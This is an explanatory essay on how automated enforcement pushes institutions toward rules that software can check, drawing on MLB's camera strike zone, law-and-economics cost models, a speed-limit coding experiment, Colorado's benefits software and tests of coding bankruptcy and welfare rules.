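# Institutional drift toward rules that machines can enforce easily

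## Rules, standards and what a machine can check

Institutional drift toward machine-enforceable rules may occur when an organisation hands the enforcement of its rules to software. The organisation gradually changes the rules, or how it applies them, so that the software can enforce them. Possible areas for this drift include welfare eligibility, credit scoring, legislative drafting and the moderation of online speech. It also bears on a broader concern, the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work in many small steps, without any AI seeking power. This section starts with baseball, where the stakes are lower but the change is recent and people have measured it precisely.

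### Two strike zones

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike or a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The call depends on the strike zone. Defector's *What is a strike* quotes the 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) rulebook, which defines the zone as the area over the plate from a line midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers down to "the hollow beneath the kneecap". Both lines depend on the batter's stance as he gets ready to swing, so the zone shortens when he crouches. Because the plate has depth, the zone is a volume, and a pitch that touches any part of it is a strike.

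Since the start of the 2026 season, umpires have still called every pitch, but another strike zone has settled challenges to their calls. Under the system MLB (2025) announced, twelve cameras track every pitch, and the pitcher, catcher or batter may challenge the call. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps the ones it wins. The cameras' zone is a flat, upright rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a man six feet tall, that is about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, however he stands. According to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, a little over four a game, and won 5,686.

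The gain was consistency. MLBPA's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, charts from the players' union, shows that the zone umpires called was closer to an oval than a box. It also changed with the count, the tally of balls and strikes, growing when the pitcher was behind and shrinking when he was ahead. Umpires called strikes on only 50 to 70% of pitches just inside the corners. On a challenge, every such pitch is now a strike, whatever the count. Players can also now appeal to a definite right answer, which *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-rating site UmpScorecards, says was missing before.

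MLB redefined the strike zone for its cameras after first trying something close to the rulebook zone. A three-dimensional version counted curving pitches as strikes if they nicked its edges. A flat zone at the front of the plate counted slow curveballs as strikes even when they clipped its edge and then landed in the dirt. The league's explainer, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), concedes that nobody who watches baseball would accept such a call. Baseball America's *Following the Rules* (2025) reported that every attempt to match the rulebook definition in trials frustrated batters, pitchers, umpires and fans. Umpires had evidently used their judgement for years to correct for flaws in the written zone, so nobody had needed to amend it.

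So the league looked for a shape that cameras could apply and that gave roughly the results people were used to, then adjusted the numbers. According to Newsday, the top edge was at 51% of the batter's height in the 2022 and 2023 trials, and MLB raised it to 53.5% in 2024 after pitchers complained. The rectangle is further from the rule's text than the failed trial versions were, and closer to practice, so machine enforcement does not always mean applying the letter of the law. But the rectangle still differs from the zone umpires had been calling, which ran from 24.2% to 55.6% of height, and it ignores both the batter's stance and the count.

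### Rules and standards

A *rule* fixes the outcome in advance from a few specified facts. For example, anyone who drives faster than 50 miles an hour pays a fine. A *standard* names a purpose or a quality, such as "drive reasonably", and leaves its application to judgement. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Facebook's speech policies developed, treats the two as ends of a continuum, with most real directives somewhere between. It describes applying a rule as categorising, which means putting the case on one side of a line, and applying a standard as balancing, which means weighing whatever is relevant in light of the purpose.

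The drafter of a rule makes the important choices in advance, while a standard leaves them to the police officer or judge who applies it. That official then has *discretion*, the authority to choose among outcomes in light of the particular case. Umpires had a good deal of it in practice. Calling strikes more generously when the batter was one ball from a walk was an accepted part of the game, though the rulebook did not provide for it.

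The rulebook strike zone is already closer to a rule than a standard, though its edges are blurry. The checked swing, where a batter starts to swing and holds back, is closer to a standard. It is a strike if he "struck at" the ball, a phrase the rulebook doesn't define further. In 2026 MLB let batters in one top-level minor league, the Pacific Coast League, appeal these calls to the cameras. I-100's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) reports that the system counted a swing once the angle between the head and handle of the bat exceeded 45 degrees. In the International League, which is at the same level but had no camera appeals, umpires had instructions to use the same threshold, even though it had been chosen for a machine. It seems to have made little difference there. The share of swings that missed went from 23% to 22.9%, compared with a fall from 25.3% to 24.1% where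 batters could appeal. Data from two leagues over two seasons isn't enough to establish why.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what a rule is meant to be about. Standing height is a proxy for where a batter's chest and knees will be when he is ready to hit. It is convenient because the league can certify it before he plays, but it fits some players badly. Bleacher Report quotes Sal Frelick objecting that a player who gets very low in his stance still has his zone set from his upright height. Using height to set the zone also gives people a reason to manipulate the measurement. MLB has independent testers measure position players without their cleats, and a research institute checks the results for manipulation. Defector's writer noted that the process lowered batters' listed heights across the league.

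Any rule produces two kinds of error. *Over-inclusion* means applying the rule to cases outside its purpose, like the curveball in the dirt, or a high pitch to a batter in a deep crouch. *Under-inclusion* means missing cases that the rule was meant to cover. For example, a batter with short legs for his height has knees below the 27% line, so a pitch at his knees can be a strike under the rulebook and still pass beneath the rectangle. The usual remedy is to allow discretion, but then different umpires give different answers. Not all legal scholars agree that standards make fewer of these errors. Keydar and colleagues also cite the opposing view that a sufficiently detailed provision separates good conduct from bad more reliably than a vague one.

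### When software can apply a rule

A rule is *machine-enforceable* when software can obtain and test its triggering facts without a person's judgement. That takes three things.

- **The facts are available as data.** The cameras supply the path of the ball, and a table supplies the batter's height. A ban on selling alcohol to minors is as definite as any speed limit, but a shop's till has no record of the customer's age, so a cashier has to look.
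- **The test is definite.** Either some part of the ball touched the rectangle or none did. A definite test need not be an exact one. The cameras have a margin of error of about a sixth of an inch, and the system still confirms or overturns calls that fall within it.
- **Nothing needs weighing.** The score, the count and the pitcher's reputation for control have no place in the calculation.

A speed limit meets all three conditions once there is a camera beside the road. "Drive reasonably" fails the last two, even with cameras, unless someone replaces "reasonably" with a number. Doing so is tempting because rules generally take more work to draft than standards but less to apply.

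### Three forms of drift

An organisation can rewrite a rule to suit automated checking (*rewritten text*). It can also keep a standard as written but add a measurable cut-off, which then decides most cases (*added threshold*). Or it can leave the text alone and either enforce only the part that software can measure or apply the text through a proxy (*changed practice*). Changed practice is the hardest to see from outside, because the organisation doesn't have to publish anything.

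The change to the strike zone is better described as an added threshold than as rewritten text. Brandt (2026), in *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone*, wrote that MLB had to rewrite its definition to accommodate the machines, but the 2026 rulebook that Defector quotes still mentions the kneecap and the stance. The percentages sit beside the old words and prevail whenever a player taps his helmet to challenge a call. UmpScorecards now grades umpires against the rectangle because, its operators argue, if the rectangle can overturn a call, it is "the operative definition of a strike".

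That description is difficult to sustain because four challenges a game cover only a tiny share of pitches, so the threshold does not directly decide most calls. It seems to affect the rest by changing how umpires call them. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* compared calls up to 25 April 2026 with calls over the same weeks of 2025, defining the zone's edge as the line where a pitch has an even chance of being called a strike. For a six-foot batter, the zone shrank from about 454 square inches to 439, with a 95% interval of 8 to 22 square inches for the loss. When the analyst restored every challenged call to the umpire's original decision and reran the model, the zone shrank by almost the same amount. Umpires had changed their own calls, most visibly on fastballs up to four inches above the 53.5% line, where the share called strikes fell from 54.3% to 40.8%. The data cover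 only a month, but the direction matches MLB's forecast.

Practice had changed in this way before the challenge system existed. FanGraphs notes that changes in how the league evaluated umpires had moved the called zone in earlier years, with no change to the rulebook. According to the union's comparison, the top of the zone used for that grading was one and a half ball-widths above the belt buckle, so umpires were already working to a measurable substitute for the rulebook's wording.

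All of this affects batters and pitchers differently. According to Brandt's figures, batters walked in 9.8% of plate appearances during the first month of 2026, which would be the highest rate since 1950 if it lasted a full season. Cold spring weather explains part of that rate, and Brandt found no direct proof that the cameras explain the rest.

### What political scientists mean by drift

In political science, "drift" has a narrower meaning. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used it for policies whose effects change while their structure stays much the same. He argued that most American social programmes survived attempts to cut them but came to cover less of the risk people faced, because the risks had changed. The textbook case is a minimum wage that legislators never raise as prices climb. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen took up the term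 in their 2005 volume *Beyond Continuity*. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, later distinguished drift from three other kinds of slow change: displacement, where new rules replace old ones; layering, where new rules go on top of old ones or alongside them; and conversion, where people put existing rules to a new use.

In that vocabulary, rewriting a rule's text is displacement, adding a threshold is layering, and changing practice is closest to conversion. None of these is drift in Hacker's sense, which requires the rule to stay the same while circumstances change. However, *Litigating Policy Drift* (Hackett, 2023) traces Hacker's kind of drift to rigid rules in changing circumstances, and in particular to fixed categories and thresholds. Machine-enforceable rules are rigid by design, so an organisation that adopts one to suit its software may also experience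 this kind of drift some years later.

### Four tests

Rules change for many reasons, and one that has become easier for a machine to check need not have changed for the machine's sake. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. Did the rule become more measurable?
2. Did the change follow or accompany automation?
3. Do documents give automation as the reason?
4. Could scale, cost-cutting, fairness or politics explain it equally well?

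Answering yes to the first two questions shows only that two things happened together. The third requires evidence of motive, and organisations seldom write down their motives. Most claims of this kind are vulnerable on the fourth.

The strike zone easily passes the first two tests. A percentage of certified height is easier to measure than the position of a kneecap, and MLB worked out the percentages during trials of the cameras. The zone does fairly well on the third test. The league's stated reasons for a flat zone at mid-plate concern what the cameras had produced in testing, and Brandt attributes the new definition directly to the machines. In its announcement, however, MLB gave reasons for having challenges, chiefly to correct missed calls at important moments, but none for the percentages.

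The fourth question is harder to answer. MLB's glossary entry, *Strike Zone*, lists redefinitions in 1963, 1969, 1988 and 1996, all made without robot umpires, and the 1969 change responded to a season in which pitchers had dominated. Precision also had uses besides enforcement. Boyle, in *The universal strike zone*, found the rulebook wording too subjective and wanted a refined definition for postgame analysis. A wish for fairness or more offence could therefore explain a smaller or more uniform zone, but it does less to explain why the new zone is based on height. Every earlier version on the glossary's list ran between parts of the body, such as the armpits, shoulders or knees. Only the version built for cameras uses the batter's measured height and ignores his stance. Automation made standing height the convenient choice, but the cameras did not strictly require it. Through 2025 the league's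 own data site, Baseball Savant (2026), drew each batter's zone from his stance at the time of the pitch, so a stance-based zone could be measured.

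## Why cheap automated checking changes which rules institutions prefer

Cameras made it convenient to base the strike zone on a player's standing height, but they didn't force MLB to do so. Whether cheap checking tempts other institutions to adopt rules that are easy to automate depends largely on what rules and standards cost them. Economists of law were studying those costs well before software could enforce much.

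### The cost of deciding in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards mainly by timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an official settles what a standard requires afterwards. Suppose a legislature wants to stop factories from dumping dangerous chemicals. It can pay scientists to test common chemicals and publish a list of banned ones, or it can ban "dangerous dumping" and let each court hear expert evidence about the chemical in front of it. The list costs more at the start, but it works out cheaper if thousands of cases involve the same few chemicals, because the courts would otherwise pay for the same research repeatedly. For a chemical that turns up once in twenty years, testing in advance is probably a waste of money.

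A simple version of this reasoning needs three costs. Let *D* be the cost of drafting a directive, *a* the cost of applying it to one case, and *e* the average cost of its errors per case, meaning the harm from over-inclusion and under-inclusion spread across all cases. Over *n* cases, the total cost is:

*D* + *n* × (*a* + *e*)

A rule usually has a higher *D* and a lower *a*. Setting the rule's total equal to the standard's and solving for *n* gives the break-even number of cases:

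*n* = (*D* of rule − *D* of standard) ÷ [(*a* + *e*) of standard − (*a* + *e*) of rule]

Above that number of cases, the rule is cheaper. If the bottom line is zero or negative, the rule saves nothing per case, so no number of cases will recover the extra drafting cost.

The formula leaves out a cost that Kaplow stressed, that of finding out what the law requires. A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, but may need a lawyer to predict what a court will think reasonable. Kaplow argued that because rules are easier to learn, people are more likely to follow them. He also separated when lawmakers make decisions from how detailed those decisions are. The list of chemicals could have three entries or three thousand, and a court applying a standard could look at one fact or fifty. So a rule doesn't have to be crude, though detail costs money to draft.

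### An invented example

Imagine a city that licenses street stalls. It currently allows any stall that "does not obstruct the pavement", and an officer visits each site to decide. The city is considering a rule that would require two metres of clear pavement beside the stall. Drafting the rule would be expensive because someone would have to survey the pavements first. The rule would also lead to more mistakes, such as rejecting a harmless stall on a narrow, quiet street or allowing one on a wide pavement outside a crowded station. The city expects 3,000 applications. All the figures are made up.

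| | Drafting | Applying, per case | Errors, per case | City's own cost, 3,000 cases | Cost including errors, 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, officer visits | 10,000 | 40 | 10 | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| Rule, clerk checks | 100,000 | 15 | 60 | 145,000 | 325,000 |
| Rule, software checks | 100,000 | 1 | 60 | 103,000 | 283,000 |

Errors fall on stallholders, who lose income, and on pedestrians, who squeeze past badly placed stalls, but they don't appear in the city's licensing budget. Counting only its own costs, the city would spend 90,000 more on drafting the rule and save 25 per application, so the rule pays off above 3,600 applications. Software that reads the pavement survey raises the saving to 39 per application and lowers the break-even number to about 2,308. With 3,000 applications, the city keeps the standard if a clerk has to do the checking and switches to the rule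 once software can do it.

That decision saves the city 27,000 and costs everyone else 150,000. With errors included, the standard costs 50 per case and the automated rule costs 61. The standard is also cheaper to draft, so it is the better choice at every volume. Automation reduced the rule's cost from 75 per case when a clerk applied it, but not by enough to justify the switch.

Complaints, appeals and compensation can push some of the error costs back onto the city. The city would prefer the standard at any volume if it bore half of those costs when a clerk does the checking, or 78% when software does. So when checking is cheap, more accountability is needed to keep an institution from choosing the worse directive.

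The prediction of drift goes beyond Kaplow, who asked which form of law costs society less. It also assumes that institutions don't count harm to other people when they choose rules, though often they can't ignore all of it. When MLB's trial strike zones produced absurd strikes, the errors fell on players and paying fans, who had more ways to make themselves heard than a rejected stallholder does.

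If buying and maintaining the software added more than 50,400 to the city's fixed costs, the break-even number would rise above 3,600, and automation would make the rule less attractive. The incentive is therefore strongest where an institution already has the software and data, or has so many cases that the fixed cost per case is small.

### Legibility

Besides changing the rule or the technology, institutions can lower the cost of applying a rule by changing what they govern. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes how states simplified land, names and settlements so that officials could administer them from a distance. Scott called the result *legibility*. Permanent surnames made it easier to tax and conscript people, and standard measures let a ministry compare harvests from villages that had each used their own units.

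One of Scott's examples is the French tax on doors and windows. The state wanted to tax larger houses more heavily, and an assessor could count the openings from the street without going inside to measure. The count was a good proxy for size until peasants began building and altering houses to have as few openings as possible. Scott wrote that the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century. The state could make up the lost revenue by charging more per opening, so it had little financial reason to abandon the proxy.

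Scott objected to simplifications that officials imposed with too little regard for the local knowledge they were discarding. He did not think legibility was always harmful. A state that wants to vaccinate its population also needs to know who lives where.

Legibility also makes later rules cheaper. Once the city in the example has a map of its pavements, it can use the map to regulate café tables or advertising boards. If the survey accounted for 60,000 of the original 100,000 cost, a second rule with otherwise identical costs would need only about 770 cases to pay off for the city. An institution that has collected data for one rule therefore has a reason to base its next rule on the same data, even if some other fact would serve the new rule's purpose better.

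### From cheaper rules to different values

An institution might adopt a cruder rule because it is cheaper to enforce, while still regarding the rule's mistakes as mistakes. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) argued that automation could also change what people count as a mistake. They contrasted two ideals. Under *equitable justice*, a judge uses discretion and moral judgement to reach the right result in the individual case. Under *codified justice*, the court applies standardised procedures to the facts, and consistency matters more than discretion. Real legal systems mix the two. Codified justice is older than AI. The article's precedents include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the grids officials use to decide disability claims, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work.

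In a common picture of law and technology, lawmakers respond to a new invention by adjusting the rules to protect the values they already had. Re and Solow-Niederman called this Rule Updating. In what they called Value Updating, using the technology also changes which values people want the law to serve.

The process they described begins with cost, because software can deliver codified justice cheaply, whereas equitable justice takes up a judge's time. Companies selling the software have a reason to advertise its consistency and point out the biases of human judges, many of which are real. As the public becomes disillusioned with human judging, discretion starts to look like a source of error. Courts rely more on factors that produce data and less on ones that don't, such as remorse. Eventually, any part of the law that still calls for a moral judgement seems inefficient.

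One example is the law of murder, which in some versions requires the killer to have acted with a "malignant heart". A legislature could replace that phrase with facts that software can test. That would make more of the criminal law suitable for automation, so the cycle could start again.

The change in values matters for the cost model because *e*, the cost of errors, depends on what people think the law is for. If people no longer expect a sentence to reflect remorse, leaving remorse out of a sentencing rule no longer counts as an error, so the measured error cost falls even though the sentences stay the same. Hildebrandt (2023) made a similar point about legal technology, arguing that a focus on efficiency favours "what is countable over what counts" and that the means people adopt often change the ends they were meant to serve.

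Re and Solow-Niederman proposed a mechanism but did not measure it in any court. They observed that legal systems had already curtailed mercy in sentencing and the power of juries to acquit against the law, for the sake of codified justice. This history makes further movement in the same direction plausible, but legislatures and courts made those earlier changes without AI, mostly for reasons such as fairness and control. Researchers would therefore need to distinguish any future effect of AI from this long-running trend.

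They did not think the outcome was inevitable. People who embrace perfect enforcement often come to appreciate imperfect enforcement once they have lived without it. Institutions can also divide the work between people and machines. The Jotwell review gives the example of video refereeing in football, where the footage generally settles whether a goal counts, but the referee has the final say on penalties and sendings-off. Its author saw a risk that the technology would push those decisions towards codified justice too, but thought it was too early to say whether that would be good for the game.

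Discretion is hard to protect by law. Re and Solow-Niederman argued that detailed protections would soon be out of date, while flexible ones would depend on judges who felt the same pressure to be efficient. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, worried that even a system combining judges and software could make the law harder to change. Judges learn, retire and react to events, but a program keeps applying the old approach until somebody updates it. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argued that past attempts to replace all standards with rules had failed and that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code would fail too. If he is right, the pressure to adopt machine-enforceable rules could produce many abandoned projects but little lasting drift.

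### The case for rules

Codified justice has attractions, and some drift towards it may be an improvement. Under the two-metre rule, neighbouring stallholders get the same answer whichever official handles their applications, and a trader can measure the pavement before buying a cart. The rule also makes it much harder for officials to cheat. Under a vaguer standard, an officer who dislikes immigrants can easily find that their stalls "obstruct the pavement", and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove the motive. Even honest officials may disagree about how to apply such a standard. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, criticised standards written by the US Supreme Court for leaving lower courts so much discretion that their decisions were often inconsistent.

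The example above favoured the standard because its officers made few costly errors. Suppose instead that bias and inconsistency raise the standard's error cost from 10 to 35 per case. The standard then costs 75 per case, the same as the rule with a clerk, so the rule with a clerk still can't repay its drafting cost. With software, the rule costs 61 per case and becomes the better choice above about 6,430 cases, counting everyone's losses. The city's own accounts would look the same as before because it ignores errors under either directive, so an outsider who saw only the budget could not tell this beneficial switch from the harmful one in the earlier example.

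Rules do not remove all bias. Whoever sets the threshold can pick one that suits some groups better than others, and a proxy may come from records that reflect earlier discrimination. Re and Solow-Niederman raised this problem about crime data, but allowed that automation might make bias easier to see and correct. A uniform rule at least applies the same threshold to everyone, which gives critics something definite to test, though their success depends on who holds the data.

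### The opposite prediction

Cheap computation could also make crude rules obsolete. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted a new form of law called the *micro-directive*. Lawmakers would state a goal, as they do with a standard, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every situation and tell people which one applied to them. For example, instead of a road having one speed limit, a display might show a driver a limit of 43 miles an hour in heavy rain and 58 on a clear evening. The driver would have the certainty of a rule, and the command would fit the circumstances about as well as a good judge's decision. Casey and Niblett thought this would give people the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

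This prediction uses Kaplow's point that rules can be detailed. Suppose the city wrote a stall rule that also took account of foot traffic, the hour and the size of the stall, and this cut error costs to 5 per case. Drafting the rule by hand might cost 2 million, and it would then cost less overall than the original standard, errors included, only above about 45,000 cases. If prediction software cut the drafting cost to 200,000, the threshold would drop to around 4,300 cases, which many more institutions have.

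But a city that ignored errors would still choose the crude rule, which costs half as much to draft and no more to apply. With 10,000 applications, the city would have to bear about 18% of the error costs before the detailed rule became cheaper. A city could bear that much, and the share needed falls as the number of cases grows. So Casey and Niblett's prediction looks most plausible for large institutions that suffer at least somewhat from their mistakes, and least plausible where the people harmed have no way to complain.

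Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better computation favours standards and judge-made law, because legal search and prediction make it easier to know how a court will apply them. Software might also make standards cheaper for officials to apply. If the stall standard cost 5 per case instead of 40, and the automated rule still cost 1, a city looking only at its own costs would need 22,500 cases to justify the rule. If both cost 1, it would never switch. The choice therefore depends on the gap between the two application costs. Software that only compares numbers with thresholds widens this gap. A language model, which is trained on text and can read a policy and apply it to a case, could narrow it, if tests show that such models apply vague standards reliably.

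Finely tailored law also has opponents. In *The Death of Law*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) weighed the rule of law against the promised efficiency of replacing general laws with norms computed for each person. One difficulty is that a speed limit computed for one driver on one evening is hard for anyone else to check, whereas people can learn and argue about a general limit together. Tailoring also requires the state to know a good deal about each driver.

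### What each side should expect to find

The two sides disagree about whether rules fit their purposes better or worse after automation. Finding more machine-enforceable rules after automation would not settle this, because Casey and Niblett's micro-directives would also be machine-enforceable.

If the drift argument is right, institutions that automate should move from standards to rules that have few conditions and use data they already hold. This should happen first where there are many cases and the people harmed by errors have little power over the institution. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion should grow, or at least stay high, while administrative costs fall. Instructions for officials to write rules that can be automated, such as Denmark's policy for new laws, would be more direct evidence than any pattern of costs. If the argument about values is also right, people should gradually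 stop seeing the lost discretion as a loss, a change that could show up in surveys or legislative debates over a decade or more.

If Casey and Niblett are right, rules should have more conditions as computation gets cheaper. Schedules that vary with circumstances should replace single cut-offs, and fewer cases should be decided wrongly. The Law & Liberty argument implies that lawmakers should keep more standards, or return to them, because people can predict their results more easily than before.

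Baseball does not fit neatly with either the drift argument or Casey and Niblett's prediction. The cameras' strike zone is modestly tailored, since it varies with each batter's height. MLB could have gone further and tailored the zone to his stance, but it chose a measurement it could take once, before the season.

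## What changes when a written policy is turned into code

The street-stall example assumed that the two-metre rule would cause the same errors whether a clerk or software applied it. That assumption favoured the software, because a programmer first has to turn the rule into code, and the code may not match the text. The programmer has to match the rule's terms to the available data and decide whatever the text leaves open. Programmers tend to leave out exceptions that depend on facts outside the data.

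### One clause, several programs

Suppose a law reads, "No person shall drive faster than the posted limit." A car's log records its speed and position once a second, and a table lists the limit on each road. In code, "faster than" becomes a comparison of two numbers, and "the posted limit" becomes an entry in the table, which may differ from the sign if nobody has updated it. "Person" is harder to translate because the log identifies the car and not the driver, so the programmer might write the code to charge the registered owner.

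The clause doesn't state how long a driver has to be over the limit, or where one offence ends and the next begins. These questions seldom mattered when an officer took one reading with a speed gun, stopped the car and wrote one ticket. A programmer working with a log of thousands of readings has to answer them. For example, a driver on roads with a limit of 50 miles an hour might exceed it three times in one trip: for 4 seconds at 51, for 40 seconds at 53, and for two minutes at 58.

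| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 164 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| Each stretch that lasts at least 10 seconds | 2 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph over | 0 |

If the log took ten readings a second, a program that counted every reading would issue 1,640 tickets for the same driving.

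Suppose the driver spent those two minutes rushing an injured passenger to hospital. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that many offences allow a defence of necessity, which might well cover this. But the log has no field for emergencies. The programmer could add a button for drivers to declare one, but somebody would have to check the claims, which would use up some of the labour that automation saves. Leaving out the exception takes less work and doesn't stop the program from running.

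### The speed-limit experiment

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, describes an experiment that recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and the researchers supplied a realistic set of speed limits. Some students were told to implement "the letter of the law", while others worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

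The students' programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that, at the high end, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour on a route that never had more than two police cars. The students had different instructions, so part of this range may come from those instructions rather than the students' own choices. Students who followed the letter of the law were especially likely to write programs that issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

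Officers usually allow drivers 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit. One reason to do so is that the car in the data exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it. A program with no tolerance would therefore fine a driver who had tried to comply. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no. The remaining student would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

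The experiment suggests that even a rule as clear as a speed limit can be definite at one level of detail and vague at another. Whether a car was above 50 at a given moment has a definite answer, but how many times the driver sped doesn't until somebody chooses a way of counting.

### Gaps in a detailed law

Italy's electoral law has the same kind of gap, even though it is long and careful. It describes in ordinary language how to divide parliamentary seats among 27 constituencies. Each step is clear, but the law doesn't specify how the steps in different constituencies fit together. This can affect who is elected, because a party that has reached its national total drops out of the later steps. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, coded three possible readings and ran them on the votes from the 2022 election. His version of the official method matched 389 of the 391 seats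 it covered. A program that took the constituencies one after another, in the order of the official worksheets, left each party's seat total unchanged but replaced four deputies. Reversing the order replaced six. Another reading left two seats empty, and the law gives no way to fill them.

This is also an argument for coding laws. Running the text as a program exposed the ambiguity, which lawyers could easily miss because no single sentence is unclear. A parliament that learns of such a gap can close it openly, but a programmer may instead pick a reading without anyone noticing. Coppola cites a case in New South Wales, where certified vote-counting software followed a defective reading of an ambiguous election law and changed the result of a council election.

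### Colorado, and who has the discretion

Colorado uses software called the Colorado Benefits Management System to decide who gets food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The legal scholar Danielle Citron made it a leading example in *Technological Due Process* (2008), where she described how programmers had written incorrect versions of the benefits rules into it. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) note in *Code-ifying the Law* that applicants for food aid had to answer whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in no relevant law or official guidance.

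In 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the federal government over errors in processing food aid, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The errors can't all be blamed on bad coding. For a moderately complicated application, a county worker could have to go through 80 screens and copy data by hand from one to another, which left plenty of room for ordinary mistakes.

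Some of the system's problems have lasted. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), an advocacy brief, says many people lost Medicaid coverage in the post-pandemic review of enrolments because the system failed to register documents they had sent in. The rule requires people to supply the documents, but the software checks whether it has a record of them. That record is a proxy, and it is wrong whenever the agency receives a document but doesn't record it.

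A caseworker who misreads a rule gets their own cases wrong, but the same mistake in code can affect people across a whole state. Colorado, for example, runs every Medicaid application through one system, and the Colorado Office of the State Auditor put enrolment at about 1.7 million in July 2023.

Public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drawing on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case but types the facts into a program that guides the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides routine cases by itself, and the remaining staff mostly maintain it, manage it or handle the public's questions and complaints.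 Discretion passes to the people who design the system, because they choose which facts it records and which interpretation of the law it applies.

Those people may have no authority to make rules. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) warns that coding legal rules lets software developers build in their own interpretation of the law. Robohub reports that the speed-limit researchers advised against outsourcing the work because details that look minor to a programmer can need a decision from someone with the power to make rules.

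In principle, a designer's choices are easier to examine than a caseworker's, because they are all in the code. But outsiders need access to the code to examine them, and according to the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source.

### Adding a lawyer

An obvious remedy is to have a lawyer work with the programmer. Escher and colleagues tested this by asking fifteen teams to translate part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The part they translated lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. Student loans survive unless repaying them would cause the borrower "undue hardship".

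The list of debts is a plain rule, since each debt needs a separate check. Only two of the fifteen tools handled it correctly, one from each kind of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought a person could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school, and coded that. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned about relief for student loans. The law students generally understood the law, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave their partners left out some situations, and the partners coded what they were given.

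With so few teams, one success in six against one in nine is weak evidence about whether lawyers help. The participants were mostly students with only a few hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large commercial projects. The teams' handling of "undue hardship" is more informative, because that phrase is a standard. Six of the nine computer science teams copied it into a question and left the user to work out what it meant. The law students knew that it called for judgement, and five of their six teams narrowed it.

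Most US courts ask, among other things, whether the borrower could keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Many of the law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, a fixed income for each size of household. This test is harsher than the law, since courts have cancelled loans for people above the line. One student said of the vaguer wording, "we won't be able to code it". Another team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have allowed borrowers small comforts such as a television or a pet.

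The researchers' recordings of the teams' conversations show that people who understood a standard made it stricter and more measurable because they thought software required it. This is direct evidence for the mechanism behind drift, though it comes from an exercise in which borrowers couldn't appeal and supervisors couldn't object. The law students also saw the limits of their tool, and none of the six would let a court use it to decide cases, while 15 of the 19 computer scientists would.

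### Language models as translators

Language models could do much of the translation from policy to code, without the flowcharts that one profession uses to explain the law to another. The Digital Benefits Network at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and the university's Massive Data Institute tested them on the rules for food aid and Medicaid in seven states. In one experiment, the researchers asked three models about eligibility without giving them any official documents, then scored the answers from 1 to 5. The answers averaged 4.3 to 4.6 for relevance, depending on the model, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. When the researchers asked for all the eligibility criteria at once, completeness fell to 2.0.

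These scores measure the quality of explanations, not error rates in code, but leaving out a condition is the same fault as dropping an exception. The chatbots also often made their mistakes in a confident tone. In the tests that also produced rules and code, the models did better with detailed prompts and simple policies, and needed human checking when the logic was complex. The models date from 2024, so today's would probably score higher.

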